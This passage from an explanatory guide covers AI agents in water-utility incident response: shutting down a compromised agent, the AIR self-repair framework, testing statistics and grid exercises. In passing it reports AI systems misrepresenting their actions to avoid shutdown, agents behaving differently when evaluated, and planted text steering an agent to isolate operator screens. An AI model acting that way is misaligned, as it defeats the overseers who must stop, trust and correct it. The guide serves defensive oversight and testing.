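If the search takes 90 minutes without the AI instead of 10 with it, nobody will be able to rule out a changed dosing program within 30 minutes, and the operator will have to dose by hand almost every time. One person can't do that for long while also running the rest of the works, so the playbook should call in a second operator as soon as the AI fails during an alert.

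The response can also cause the outage. If the agent runs on the contractor's servers and gets its data through the gateway, step 3 cuts the agent off, so the outward data feed needs its own path.

### When the AI may be compromised

The signs are different in this case: the agent's identity appears on a machine where it has no reason to be, the agent requests something unrelated to the incident, or its stated reason does not match its action. Any one of these is enough for the analyst, the shift operator or the commander, acting alone, to stop the agent, because an unnecessary stop does little harm if the fallback works.

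Stopping the agent must not depend on its cooperation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that some AI systems misrepresent their actions to avoid a shutdown. The person who stops the agent removes it from the register and revokes its credentials, and the policy software then blocks all its further requests. Staff also cancel the agent's pending approval requests and end the sessions of any other agents it started. Measures that protect the plant, such as the closed gateway, stay in place until a person has reviewed them. Staff then continue the response as if the AI were unavailable. They follow the same steps whether the agent malfunctioned or followed instructions in planted text.

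Responders should copy the agent's records before anyone resets or updates it. These include its standing instructions, the prompts, the text it retrieved, its memory, its tool calls with their results, and the version of the model. Without the retrieved text, an investigator can't find an instruction that an attacker planted there. Running the agent again is a poor substitute for the records, because the same prompt can lead to different actions. If a vendor hosts the model, the contract should require the vendor to keep these records until the utility agrees they can be deleted.

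Next, staff have to check the agent's earlier decisions. Suppose it has closed 4,000 alerts since someone last verified that it was working properly. Staff should reread every closed alert about the gateway, the vendor accounts and the engineering workstation, perhaps 60 in all, and can take a random sample of the rest. If 300 sampled alerts contain no wrong closures, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of those other 3,940 closures were wrong. That could still leave almost 40 mistakes, so staff should reread every alert that concerns the plant even if the sample contains none. They should also review accounts the agent re-enabled and machines it marked as clean.

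The utility's manager should switch the agent back on only when:

- staff know what went wrong and have fixed it, or have gone back to a version from before the problem
- the agent has new credentials, and staff have compared its permissions with the playbook
- the agent handles a replay of the incident correctly, including any planted text
- staff have finished checking its earlier decisions about the plant

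Even then, the agent should start by proposing actions and regain its other permissions one by one. If nobody can find the cause, it should not get them back.

### Can an agent clean up after itself?

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a framework for building some of this response into the agent. Developers write each incident rule as a trigger that names a tool, a check that describes an incident in ordinary language, and a remedy that lists what to do about it. In one example, a simulated household robot pours coffee over a switched-on television. The trigger is the "pour" action, the check is whether liquid has landed on an electrical appliance, and the remedy is to switch off the appliance and then wipe up the spill.

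After each action, the agent checks the rules for the tool it just used. It inspects its surroundings, reads the latest results and decides whether an incident has happened. If so, it carries out the remedy and abandons its original task. It then writes a new rule that blocks similar plans before they reach a tool.

Xiao and colleagues tested this with three kinds of agent, all running on GPT-5, and judged the outcomes by hand. These are the totals from their results:

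| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Incidents when the agent repeated a set of tasks (rounds 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 567 | 542 | All 122 that it could repair | 54, 6, 0 |
| Simulated household robot | 143 | 143 | 134 | 67, 5, 2 |
| Uses a web browser | 47 | 44 | 43 | 8, 1, 0 |

The detection check took 7 to 12 seconds on average, and the repair took 11 to 26 seconds. The checks made harmless tasks take at least 40% longer. The agents raised no false alarms in 85 harmless tasks, but a sample that small is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%. The browser agent also finished only 8 of its 35 harmless tasks, for reasons unrelated to the framework.

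The most useful result for a playbook author comes from Xiao and colleagues, who removed the written remedies and left the agent to work out its own. The share of successful repairs fell from over 90% for both the household robot and the browser agent to 81% and 77% respectively, and the agents took longer. Working out a repair during an incident is hard for a language model, as it is for people.

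The framework has two weaknesses that matter for a plant. First, it reacts only after the agent has acted. In 18 of the 25 kinds of incident in the coding tests, repair was impossible because the agent had already done something irreversible, such as deleting a file. Second, the agent judges its own conduct. An attacker who plants text to make the utility's agent isolate the operator screens may also convince it that isolating them was correct. Xiao and colleagues suggest passing cases to a person when the agent is unsure, but this may not catch an agent that has been deceived, because it may be confident in its judgment.

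The blocking rules reduced repeat incidents sharply, but the three rounds used the same tasks, so the result doesn't show how well the rules work on new tasks. At the utility, a person should approve each new rule before it takes effect, because an overly broad rule could stop the agent from closing the gateway in the next attack. Remedies written by an AI need the same review, because GPT-5 sometimes proposed impossible ones, such as restoring a deleted file, when it wrote the incident rules. The tests did not cover security operations or industrial equipment, so the framework can supplement the central permission check but not replace it.

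### Playbooks that software can read

People can follow a playbook on paper, but software can't run it. A playbook stored inside one vendor's product is hard to move to another. CACAO, short for Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations, is an open format from the standards organisation OASIS for writing playbooks as structured text. A simplified version of Gate 2 could look like this in version 2.0:

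```json
"action--gate-2": {
  "type": "action",
  "name": "GATE 2: isolate the engineering workstation",
  "timeout": 600000,
  "commands": [{
    "type": "manual",
    "command": "Check the session log. Phone the shift operator. Approve or refuse."
  }],
  "agent": "individual--analyst",
  "on_success": "action--isolate-workstation",
  "on_failure": "action--call-commander"
}
```

In a real file, the identifiers end in long random strings. A person carries out any command of type "manual". The word "agent" means whoever performs the command, which here is the analyst, not an AI. The timeout is in milliseconds and equals ten minutes. If the analyst approves, the playbook moves to the isolation step. If time runs out, it moves to the step that calls the commander.

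The fragment has only two exits, an easily overlooked mistake. A refusal has to count either as success, which would isolate the workstation against the analyst's wishes, or as failure, which would treat the refusal the same as no answer. Storing the analyst's answer and adding a branch for each case would fix this. Structured text makes such errors easier to find, because a program can check that every gate has a time limit, a deputy and a separate path for refusal. But the format doesn't enforce the gate. If the isolation script holds a permanent credential, an agent with access to the script can run it without going through the playbook.

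CACAO was still immature at its most recent assessment in the sources used here. Schlette's dissertation, *Collaborative Security with Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2023), lists its main weaknesses as premature definitions of workflow actions, low adoption and a small community. One of the joint papers in the dissertation describes converting 79 security advisories for industrial equipment into CACAO playbooks. The advisories mostly recommended updates, and many of the other remedies were less practical. Vague advice stays vague in a structured format, and a plant that can't install an update at short notice gains little from an automated instruction to do so. Akbari Gurabi, Nitz and colleagues (2024), in *Requirements for Playbook-Assisted Cyber Incident Response, Reporting and Automation*, interviewed experts about what organisations need before they can move to structured playbooks and present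 their framework as a first step.

### Stale playbooks and stressed readers

A playbook this detailed is likely to go out of date soon, because its phone numbers, device names and vendor accounts all change, and so does the AI. The largest study of playbooks supports this concern. In *Do You Play It by the Books?*, Schlette, Empl and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,221 playbooks from 14 sources, surveyed 147 people and interviewed nine security professionals. In the version submitted for review, which is part of Schlette's dissertation, they conclude that organisations can't use published playbooks as they are. Much of the content concerns tools and ticketing, which each organisation handles differently. Playbooks also need updating when the organisation changes, for example when it starts operating in a country with other reporting rules, and they become obsolete when it discards the technology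 they cover.

The utility can reduce upkeep by keeping details that change out of the steps. The playbook names a role, such as the on-call operator, and a single list links each role to a person and a phone number. Several playbooks can share the step that closes the gateway, so staff need to correct it only once. If the playbook is machine-readable, a script can check every night that each account and device still exists. A change of equipment, vendor or AI model should prompt a review.

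The other objection is that nobody reads a long document during an attack. In the first exercise by Stevens and colleagues, two experienced technicians spotted the staged attack within 12 minutes and finished investigating within an hour. Both credited their experience more than the playbook, and one said that at some point "looking at the playbook just slowed me down". The junior technician noticed the attack only after 14 days and then needed four hours to trace it. Under stress, the technician read both available playbooks to find the right one because neither was clearly marked. A supervisor rejected three early reports because they lacked detail. In the second exercise, the junior technician missed the attack.

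The experienced technicians also found the playbooks short on detail, and one had to search the web for commands that the playbook could have included. The utility can add that detail without slowing anyone down by putting the triggers, gates and phone numbers on a one-page card and the exact commands in an appendix. Novices did better in the third exercise, after the organisation had revised its playbooks and the procedures around them. This evidence is thin because only five people took part in the exercises, and practice may explain part of the improvement, since one of the novices had already been through two of them.

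Software gates protect the plant even if nobody opens the playbook. An analyst who has forgotten Gate 4 still can't restore the workstation from one account. The same gates can block a person who has a good reason to depart from the playbook, so the utility also needs an emergency account that only people, not the AI, can use. Each login to that account should set off an alarm to the manager. The shift operator's switch from automatic to manual dosing should be a physical switch on the pump panel that works without a login.

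## How is the plan tested, and how often?

The utility has to test the AI, the people who review its proposals and the procedure for working without the AI, because any one can fail while the other two work. The AI needs retesting whenever its model, instructions or tools change. Reviewers need to be tested with errors planted in their ordinary work, and the crew should run a whole shift without the AI at least once a year. The industry's large exercises mostly give organisations practice in working together, and the evidence that they improve later responses is weak.

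### What each method can and cannot show

| Method | What happens | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | People talk through an invented incident | Unclear authority, missing deputies, wrong phone numbers | Whether anyone can carry out the steps, or how fast |
| Functional drill | Staff carry out one part of the plan, such as revoking the agent's credentials | Real times, forgotten passwords, commands that fail | How the whole response fits together |
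| Cyber range or digital twin | People or AI defend a simulated network; a digital twin is a simulation that copies one particular plant | How defenders cope with an attacker who reacts to them | Anything the simulation leaves out |
| Hardware test bench | Real controllers run a simulated process | What a controller does when someone reboots or isolates it | Effects on pumps, pipes and computers that are not on the bench |
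| Shadow mode | The AI works on live data, and software records its proposals without carrying them out | How often it would disturb this plant needlessly | What its actions would have caused |
| Adversarial testing | Testers try to deceive or misuse the AI | Particular weaknesses | That no other weaknesses exist |

A tabletop exercise takes an afternoon and can reveal, for example, that the deputy for Gate 4 left the company last year. But the shift operator only has to say "I would switch to manual dosing", whereas a drill would show whether the changeover works.

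CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to begin testing an AI on infrastructure built for the purpose, where simple simulations allow many quick attempts. Later tests should use more realistic equipment, including hardware in the loop, which connects real controllers to a simulated process. The AI should reach the production system only after enough of this testing. Virtual controllers are sufficient when the physical effects don't matter. The utility could use them to check that the agent calls the right script, but it needs a real dosing controller to find out what a reboot does to the pump.

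A test bench also has to include the relevant systems connected to the computer being updated. Testing only the updated computer would not have caught the problem with the software update that shut down the Hatch nuclear plant.

Shadow mode is the best source of realistic noise, but a run may include no attacks. If the utility has one serious intrusion a year on average, a three-month run has about a 78% chance of including none. Staff must also hide the AI's proposals from the analysts on duty. Otherwise the analysts will act on them, and the record will no longer show how the response would have gone without the AI.

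### Why live tests on the plant are limited

A live test on operational technology (OT) can do the same damage as an attack. One security test halted a gas utility's deliveries. CISA and its partners say that when an AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

The utility also has only one plant, so it can't disconnect the operator screens 300 times to count the failures. It may wait weeks for a planned outage to do it even once. The safety engineer will rightly refuse to switch off the independent safety system for a test, so nobody will see how the response would go if that system failed at the same time.

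Some live testing is still reasonable. The AI can read copies of plant data, and staff can use a planned outage to check that an isolated workstation returns to its earlier state. They should also check whether the AI's connection disturbs the network, since OT equipment often has strict timing requirements. In a fictional example from CISA and its partners, an AI that predicts generator failures is not allowed to push network traffic above 80% of bandwidth.

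### First test: replaying incidents to the AI

The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that vendors' claims, demonstrations and limited testing don't show that a tool will work in a real environment. It wants organisations to test tools in their own environment, with noisy data, missing information and malicious activity.

The utility therefore needs a library of scenarios. Some replay its own past alerts. Others adapt attacks on other plants, with new names and times, because the model's training data may include accounts of the originals. Many should contain no attack, only a vendor's urgent repair or a broken sensor. Before the test, the analyst, the shift operator and the safety engineer list the acceptable actions for each scenario. A wrong containment is any containment not on that list. For example, the list would allow isolating a laptop that shows convincing but false signs of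 ransomware, but not isolating the operator screens on the same evidence.

Replaying a recorded incident can test only the AI's first action, because the log shows what followed the original response, not what would have followed the AI's. Testing later steps requires a simulation that responds to the AI's actions. Testers have to count the intrusions the AI failed to contain as well as its wrong containments, since an AI that never acts makes no wrong containments.

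#### The rule of three

Suppose the AI completes 300 scenarios without a wrong containment. Its true error rate is probably not zero. If the rate is p per scenario and the scenarios are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^300. Testers can find the highest rate that is still compatible with the result by asking when this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.0099

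If the true rate were above about 1%, a clean run of 300 trials would happen less than 5% of the time. This follows from the rule of three, a statistical shortcut that puts the 95% upper bound on the rate at roughly 3/n after n clean trials. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. This is why 300 kept appearing in the utility's earlier calculations about closed alerts and isolated laptops.

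One wrong containment in the 300 scenarios raises the bound to about 1.6%. To get back to 1%, the utility would need about 470 scenarios with no more than that one error. Staff should set the number of scenarios before testing starts, because a team that keeps adding them until the result looks good can eventually pass by chance.

The bound covers the whole mix of scenarios. If only 20 of the 300 involve closing the remote-access gateway, a clean run bounds the error rate for the gateway at about 14%. The harm from a 1% error rate also depends on the action. An AI that handles 400 alerts a year at that rate would make four wrong containments. At the invented costs used earlier, these errors would total $800 a year for office laptops and $8 million for the operator screens. Testing also cannot establish the very low error rates that chlorine dosing requires. Showing that an error happens less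 than once in 100,000 cases would take 300,000 independent clean trials, so the utility has to rely on blocking the AI's access to the pumps.

#### Why related scenarios count for less

Few utilities can invent 300 different incidents. Staff are more likely to write 30 and make ten versions of each by changing the time, the machine names and the vendor. If the AI handles one version correctly, it will probably handle the other nine correctly too, so they add little information. A standard approximation for the number of independent trials that such a set is worth is

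n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of versions per incident and ρ measures how alike the results within one incident are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same).

| Likeness of results within an incident (ρ) | 300 scenarios are worth | Upper bound after a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

If a test produces no errors, there are none to compare, so ρ can't be estimated from the results. The cautious choice is to count incidents instead of versions and claim only the 10%. Utilities could support a stronger claim by pooling their incidents, perhaps through an industry group. Running one scenario ten times has the same weakness, and it measures only how much the model's answers vary by chance.

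Versions are still useful for finding specific faults. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that current evaluations of AI agents can be sensitive to small changes in meaning and only partly reflect real conditions. If the AI isolates a machine called "ENG-WS-2" but not the same machine under another name, staff have found a fault worth fixing, whatever the overall error rate.

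#### Tests that the AI has effectively seen

After a failure, engineers will adjust the AI's instructions until it passes, so its score on those scenarios is then a poor guide to how it will do on new ones. Canale's alert-sorting design, for example, did worse on new periods than on those he had used to develop it. The utility should keep perhaps a third of its scenarios hidden from the engineers and the vendor, and replace any that leak.

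The Directorate and its partners also report that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. Shadow mode partly checks for this because the agent receives the same live data as it would in service. For example, an AI might make no errors in 300 replays but propose six wrong containments in 200 live cases. If its true error rate were 1%, it would make six or more errors in 200 cases less than 2% of the time, so the replays were probably too easy or the AI recognised them as tests. In either case, the utility should use the worse result.

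The 1% bound also doesn't apply to an attacker, who looks for a scenario that works instead of choosing one at random. Testers should therefore run adversarial tests separately and, like Canale's simulated attacker, rewrite the planted text after each failed attempt. It would be useful to give the utility a list of the cover stories that worked, how many attempts each took, and whether the policy software blocked the resulting action. The Directorate's guidance also recommends chaos testing, in which testers deliberately break parts of the system, for example by cutting off the login records halfway through an investigation.

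Replaying 300 scenarios would occupy one graphics card for 100 hours at 20 minutes each, the time Gao and colleagues' agent needed for a short plan. After a small change, staff could first run 60 scenarios. If the AI passed them all, its error rate could still be as high as about 5%, but a serious fault would probably show up within a day. The AI should only propose actions until it has passed all 300.

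### Second test: planting wrong recommendations

The utility can add wrong recommendations to its reviewers' ordinary work over several months to measure what share of the AI's wrong proposals they stop.

A safety engineer and an analyst who takes no shifts write the planted errors. These could include a request to isolate the operator screens when the intruder touched only the engineering workstation, a summary that leaves out a login, or an alert that the AI has wrongly cleared. The logs must contain enough evidence for a careful reviewer to notice each error. The policy software identifies planted items by a marker that reviewers can't see and never issues a credential for them, so approving one has no effect. After the decision, the reviewer learns that the item was planted and sees the evidence. When a real incident begins, the software withdraws all planted items.

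Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 40. The estimated catch rate is 75%, but 40 is a small number. One common way to express the uncertainty is to keep every true rate c for which the observed 75% would be unsurprising, meaning within 1.96 standard errors:

|0.75 − c| ≤ 1.96 × √(c(1 − c)/40)

This holds if reviewers catch between about 60% and 86% of the AI's wrong containments. The utility should base its decisions on the lower figure. If 30% of containments are wrong, as in Barnes's simulation, and reviewers catch 60% of those, requiring approval is worthwhile as long as the delay does less than 18% as much damage as a wrong containment.

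The interval also limits what the utility can learn about training. If reviewers catch 34 of 40 errors after a course, the improvement from 75% to 85% could easily be chance. Splitting the errors into 20 wrong proposals and 20 wrongly cleared alerts makes the estimates even rougher, since 15 catches out of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 53% to 89%. The split is still useful because wrong clearances misled Bono's analysts far more than false accusations did.

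The average catch rate can be good even when one analyst performs poorly. Three analysts might each catch nine errors out of ten while the fourth catches three, which also makes 30 of 40, and the gate offers little protection on the fourth analyst's nights. The manager should respond with training or a second reviewer. Analysts who expect punishment for a missed error will refuse more requests, and refusing every request would catch all 40 errors. The test must therefore also record how many good recommendations reviewers refuse.

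The planted errors are likely to make reviewers look better than they are. Someone who sees an error every week is more alert than someone who hasn't seen one for a year. Keeping planted errors to a small share of all requests reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

### Third test: a shift without the AI

The Australian Cyber Security Centre asks organisations to test how cyber defence continues when AI tools fail, are compromised or produce unreliable outputs. Each case needs its own test, because a tool that stops responding is much easier to notice than one that gives misleading outputs.

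For the first run, the utility chooses a day shift when the treated-water tanks are full and a second operator and the safety engineer are on site. The independent safety system stays on, and the manager informs the drinking-water regulator beforehand. At a time the crew doesn't know, the manager removes the agent from the register and an exercise controller raises a test alert about a vendor login. Observers record how long it takes for someone to notice that the agent is gone, for the analyst to collect the logs by hand, and for the shift operator to have the chlorine within limits on manual dosing. The crew then works the rest of the shift without the AI, because a one-hour drill can't show whether one operator can dose by hand and run the works until evening.

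Suppose four crews need 14, 17, 19 and 31 minutes to return to manual dosing, and the treated water in the tanks lasts 30 minutes while dosing is stopped. The plan has failed, even though the average is about 20 minutes, because an attack may come while the slowest crew is on duty. If the crews are comparable, there is a one in five chance that a fifth crew will take longer than all of the first four, so even 31 minutes is not a safe upper limit. The utility should find out what held up the slowest crew, then either fix it or increase the time available.

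In another run, the agent stays on and the exercise controllers feed it a false timeline, in which the intruder never got past the gateway. The crew has to notice that the account conflicts with the pump gauge or the login records, stop the agent and cancel its pending requests. Observers time each step. CISA and its partners recommend training plant staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses, which this run lets them practice. Afterwards, staff should bring the agent back using the playbook's checklist, because that procedure can fail too.

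### When to test again

US electricity grid rules require utilities to test their incident response plans every 15 or 36 months, depending on the standard. An AI vendor may replace its model several times between tests, so utilities also need to retest when something changes.

| Event | What staff repeat | What the AI may do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or changed instructions | All replays, including the hidden ones | Propose only |
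| New tool or permission | Replays and adversarial tests that use it | Use its old tools only |
| New equipment, vendor or network connection in the plant | Scenarios that involve the change, then shadow mode | Take no automatic action on the affected machines |
| Wrong containment or missed intrusion | That incident, plus new ones of the same kind | Everything except that kind of action |
| New analysts or a redesigned approval screen | Planted errors | Carry on, with a second reviewer at the gates |
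| Revised playbook | Tabletop exercise and a call to every number in it | Carry on |
| Twelve months since the last full test | All three tests | Propose only, once the permission has expired |

The third row is easy to forget because nobody has changed the AI, but a test result holds only for conditions like those in the test. NIST's concept note for critical infrastructure gives the example of AI monitoring systems that are monitored for changes "outside verified regions of validity". The utility's test record should list the conditions tested, such as the software versions, the connected vendors and the range of water demand. A summer with twice the usual demand would then count as a change.

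The control software can run the same 20 scenarios every night and compare the results with those of previous weeks to catch model changes that the vendor has not announced. Individual answers will vary by chance, but if the AI suddenly handles five of the scenarios differently, someone should call the vendor.

### What to watch every day

Daily monitoring can reveal changes between tests. The limits below are invented and would need adjusting to the utility's own records.

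| Measure | What a change may mean | Result that reduces autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposals that reviewers refuse | The AI has changed, or the reviewers have | None alone; no refusals in 100 proposals triggers a round of planted errors |
| Time from request to approval | Reviewers have stopped reading the evidence | A typical time below one minute for a week; the gate then needs two people |
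| Proposals per day | Drift, a lost data source or an attack | A count outside the normal range that no attack or outage explains; the AI may then only propose |
| Wrong containments | The AI performs worse than in the tests | Four among the last 100 isolated laptops, or one closure of the gateway that the playbook does not allow |
| Requests that the policy software blocked | The agent is malfunctioning or compromised | One request to a dosing controller; staff stop the agent |

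A low refusal rate can be a sign of good advice or of no checking. If the AI is wrong in a share q of its proposals, and reviewers stop a share r of the wrong ones and refuse a share b of the good ones, the refusal rate is

qr + (1 − q)b

These figures assume that reviewers never refuse a good proposal. A refusal rate of 2% could mean that the AI is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers catch every error, or that it is wrong 20% of the time and reviewers catch a tenth of its errors. In 1,000 proposals, no errors get through in the first case and 180 get through in the second. Planted errors can distinguish the two cases because they provide an estimate of the share of errors that reviewers catch. If reviewers catch between 60% and 86% of the planted errors, a refusal rate of 2% implies that the AI is wrong in about 2.3% to 3.3% of cases, provided that its real errors are no harder to spot than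 the planted ones.

An AI drifts when it becomes less accurate as conditions move away from those in its training data. CISA and its partners suggest detecting drift with statistical process control, which factories use to tell when a machine has gone out of adjustment. If the AI proposes an average of nine isolations a day and the cases arrive independently, the standard deviation is √9 = 3. Three standard deviations above the average is 18, so a day with 19 needs an explanation. A day with none does too, since the agent may have lost its connection to the logs. The first step in the table is to investigate, because a sudden rise may also be a real attack, and switching the agent off would then be the wrong reaction.

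The limit for laptops detects a change from the tested rate. If the true rate of wrong containments were still 1%, four or more in 100 would happen only about 2% of the time. To count wrong containments, someone has to examine every isolated laptop within a day or two and record whether isolating it was justified. The Directorate and its partners recommend prioritizing cases where a guardrail stopped the agent or a person refused its request.

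Nobody who gains from a pass should sign off the results. The SOC contractor can run the replays, but it should not certify its own agent. The safety engineer signs the results of the fallback test and of any test that concerns plant equipment. The incident commander signs changes to the playbook, and the utility's manager, who answers for the outcome, signs the permission. The signed record lists the model version, instructions, tools, scenarios and expiry date. Withdrawing a permission needs no signature. The software does it when a limit is crossed, and any analyst or operator on duty can do it earlier.

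### What real exercises have found

In June 2024, CISA ran a tabletop exercise in which participants worked through how their organisations would share information and cooperate during a cyber security incident involving an AI-enabled system. CISA held a second exercise with industry, government and international partners to learn what AI incidents require beyond the usual procedures, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The lessons were meant for a playbook on AI security incidents. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* covers voluntary information sharing about such incidents, and CISA's guidance on AI in OT refers readers to it.

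The water utility could use this material for the part of its plan that covers a compromised agent. WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience*, a notice from the American water sector's information-sharing centre, notes that CISA published the scenario. But the AI system was the target in these exercises, and they did not test whether an AI responder isolates the wrong machine or whether a reviewer would notice.

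GridEx, the largest security exercise for the North American electricity industry, is held every two years by the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), part of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). More than 370 organisations took part in GridEx VIII in November 2025, up from about 250 in 2023 (SecurityWeek, 2025). The scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026). NERC published its findings in March 2026, and the next exercise is in 2027 (American Public Power Association, 2026).

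ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* reproduces NERC's summary of the main recommendations. The organisations that coordinate the grid and the industry's national council should improve communication to keep working together in a large emergency. Military bases and their suppliers need a shared understanding of how much power the bases require. Governments should help the industry find legal ways to deal with drones, which Utility Dive describes as a growing concern among grid operators. These recommendations all concern relations between organisations, which no single utility could have tested alone.

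Smaller companies can now join GridEx more easily. In *GridEx VIII*, Graham, the security chief of a power cooperative, describes a cut-down version with two short scenarios, one physical and one on cyber security, and a set of slides with notes for a tabletop discussion. He points out that utilities can use either the scenarios or the slides to meet their legal test requirements. The slides are a good way to discuss who decides, but a utility that uses only the slides may meet the requirements without anyone operating any controls.

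The US Department of Energy runs a more realistic exercise, Liberty Eclipse, on Plum Island, off New York, where utilities defend equipment that resembles their own against real attack techniques. Homeland Security News Wire's *On Plum Island, DOE Trains Utilities, Protection Teams to Defend the Grid* lists four kinds of attacker in one recent exercise: unskilled and noisy ones, criminals stealing data, vandals, and skilled intruders who work quietly to cause a physical effect. Tests of an AI should include the same range of attackers, because an AI that catches only the noisy ones may still get a good average score.

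In July 2026, more than 1,000 troops and civilian experts took part in Cyber Shield, an exercise led by the US National Guard. SC Media's *National Guard’s Cyber Shield exercise focuses on power sector defense* (2026) reports that the exercise added a physical component to a simulated power grid. In these accounts of GridEx VIII, Liberty Eclipse and Cyber Shield, people respond without any mention of AI tools, so the exercises don't measure whether an AI would have helped.

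An exercise like Liberty Eclipse could test each team against two attacks, one with an AI assistant and one without. Half of the teams would have the assistant first, so that practice would not distort the comparison. Observers would record the time to containment, the access the intruder still had and the healthy machines the team cut off. An exercise with 20 teams would reveal only large differences, but it would still provide better evidence for plants than the simulations of office networks that most claims about AI responders now rely on.

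### Do exercises improve later responses?

Much of the evidence comes from people who organise exercises or take part in them. RTO Insider's *NERC* reports that representatives of NERC and the federal government said the 2021 exercise, GridEx VI, had helped the industry prepare for current threats. After the 2023 exercise, Daily Energy Insider reported that several participants had begun carrying out the recommendations. Manny Cancel, who headed the E-ISAC, said that lessons learned have "no use if we don't put them into practice".

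These statements are plausible, but they don't measure how anyone performed in a later attack. The recurring findings also raise some doubt. The 2023 exercise led to recommendations on keeping voice and data links working and on coordination between industry and government, and the 2025 exercise again found that communication in a large emergency needed work. Participants may not have applied the earlier lessons, or the later scenario may have been harder.

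The playbook exercises by Stevens and colleagues are closer to a measurement. Novices did better in the last round, but the exercises were too small to be conclusive.

Comparing utilities that exercise with those that don't would not show whether exercises improve the response to real attacks. Companies that join GridEx may have more security staff to begin with, and serious attacks are too rare to provide many cases. A utility can still measure the particular skills it trains. If its slowest crew took 31 minutes to return to manual dosing and takes 18 after two years of drills, that crew has become faster at something it would have to do in any attack on the dosing controllers. The drill should come at a different hour each year and start from a different fault, so that crews don't just learn to pass one particular drill.
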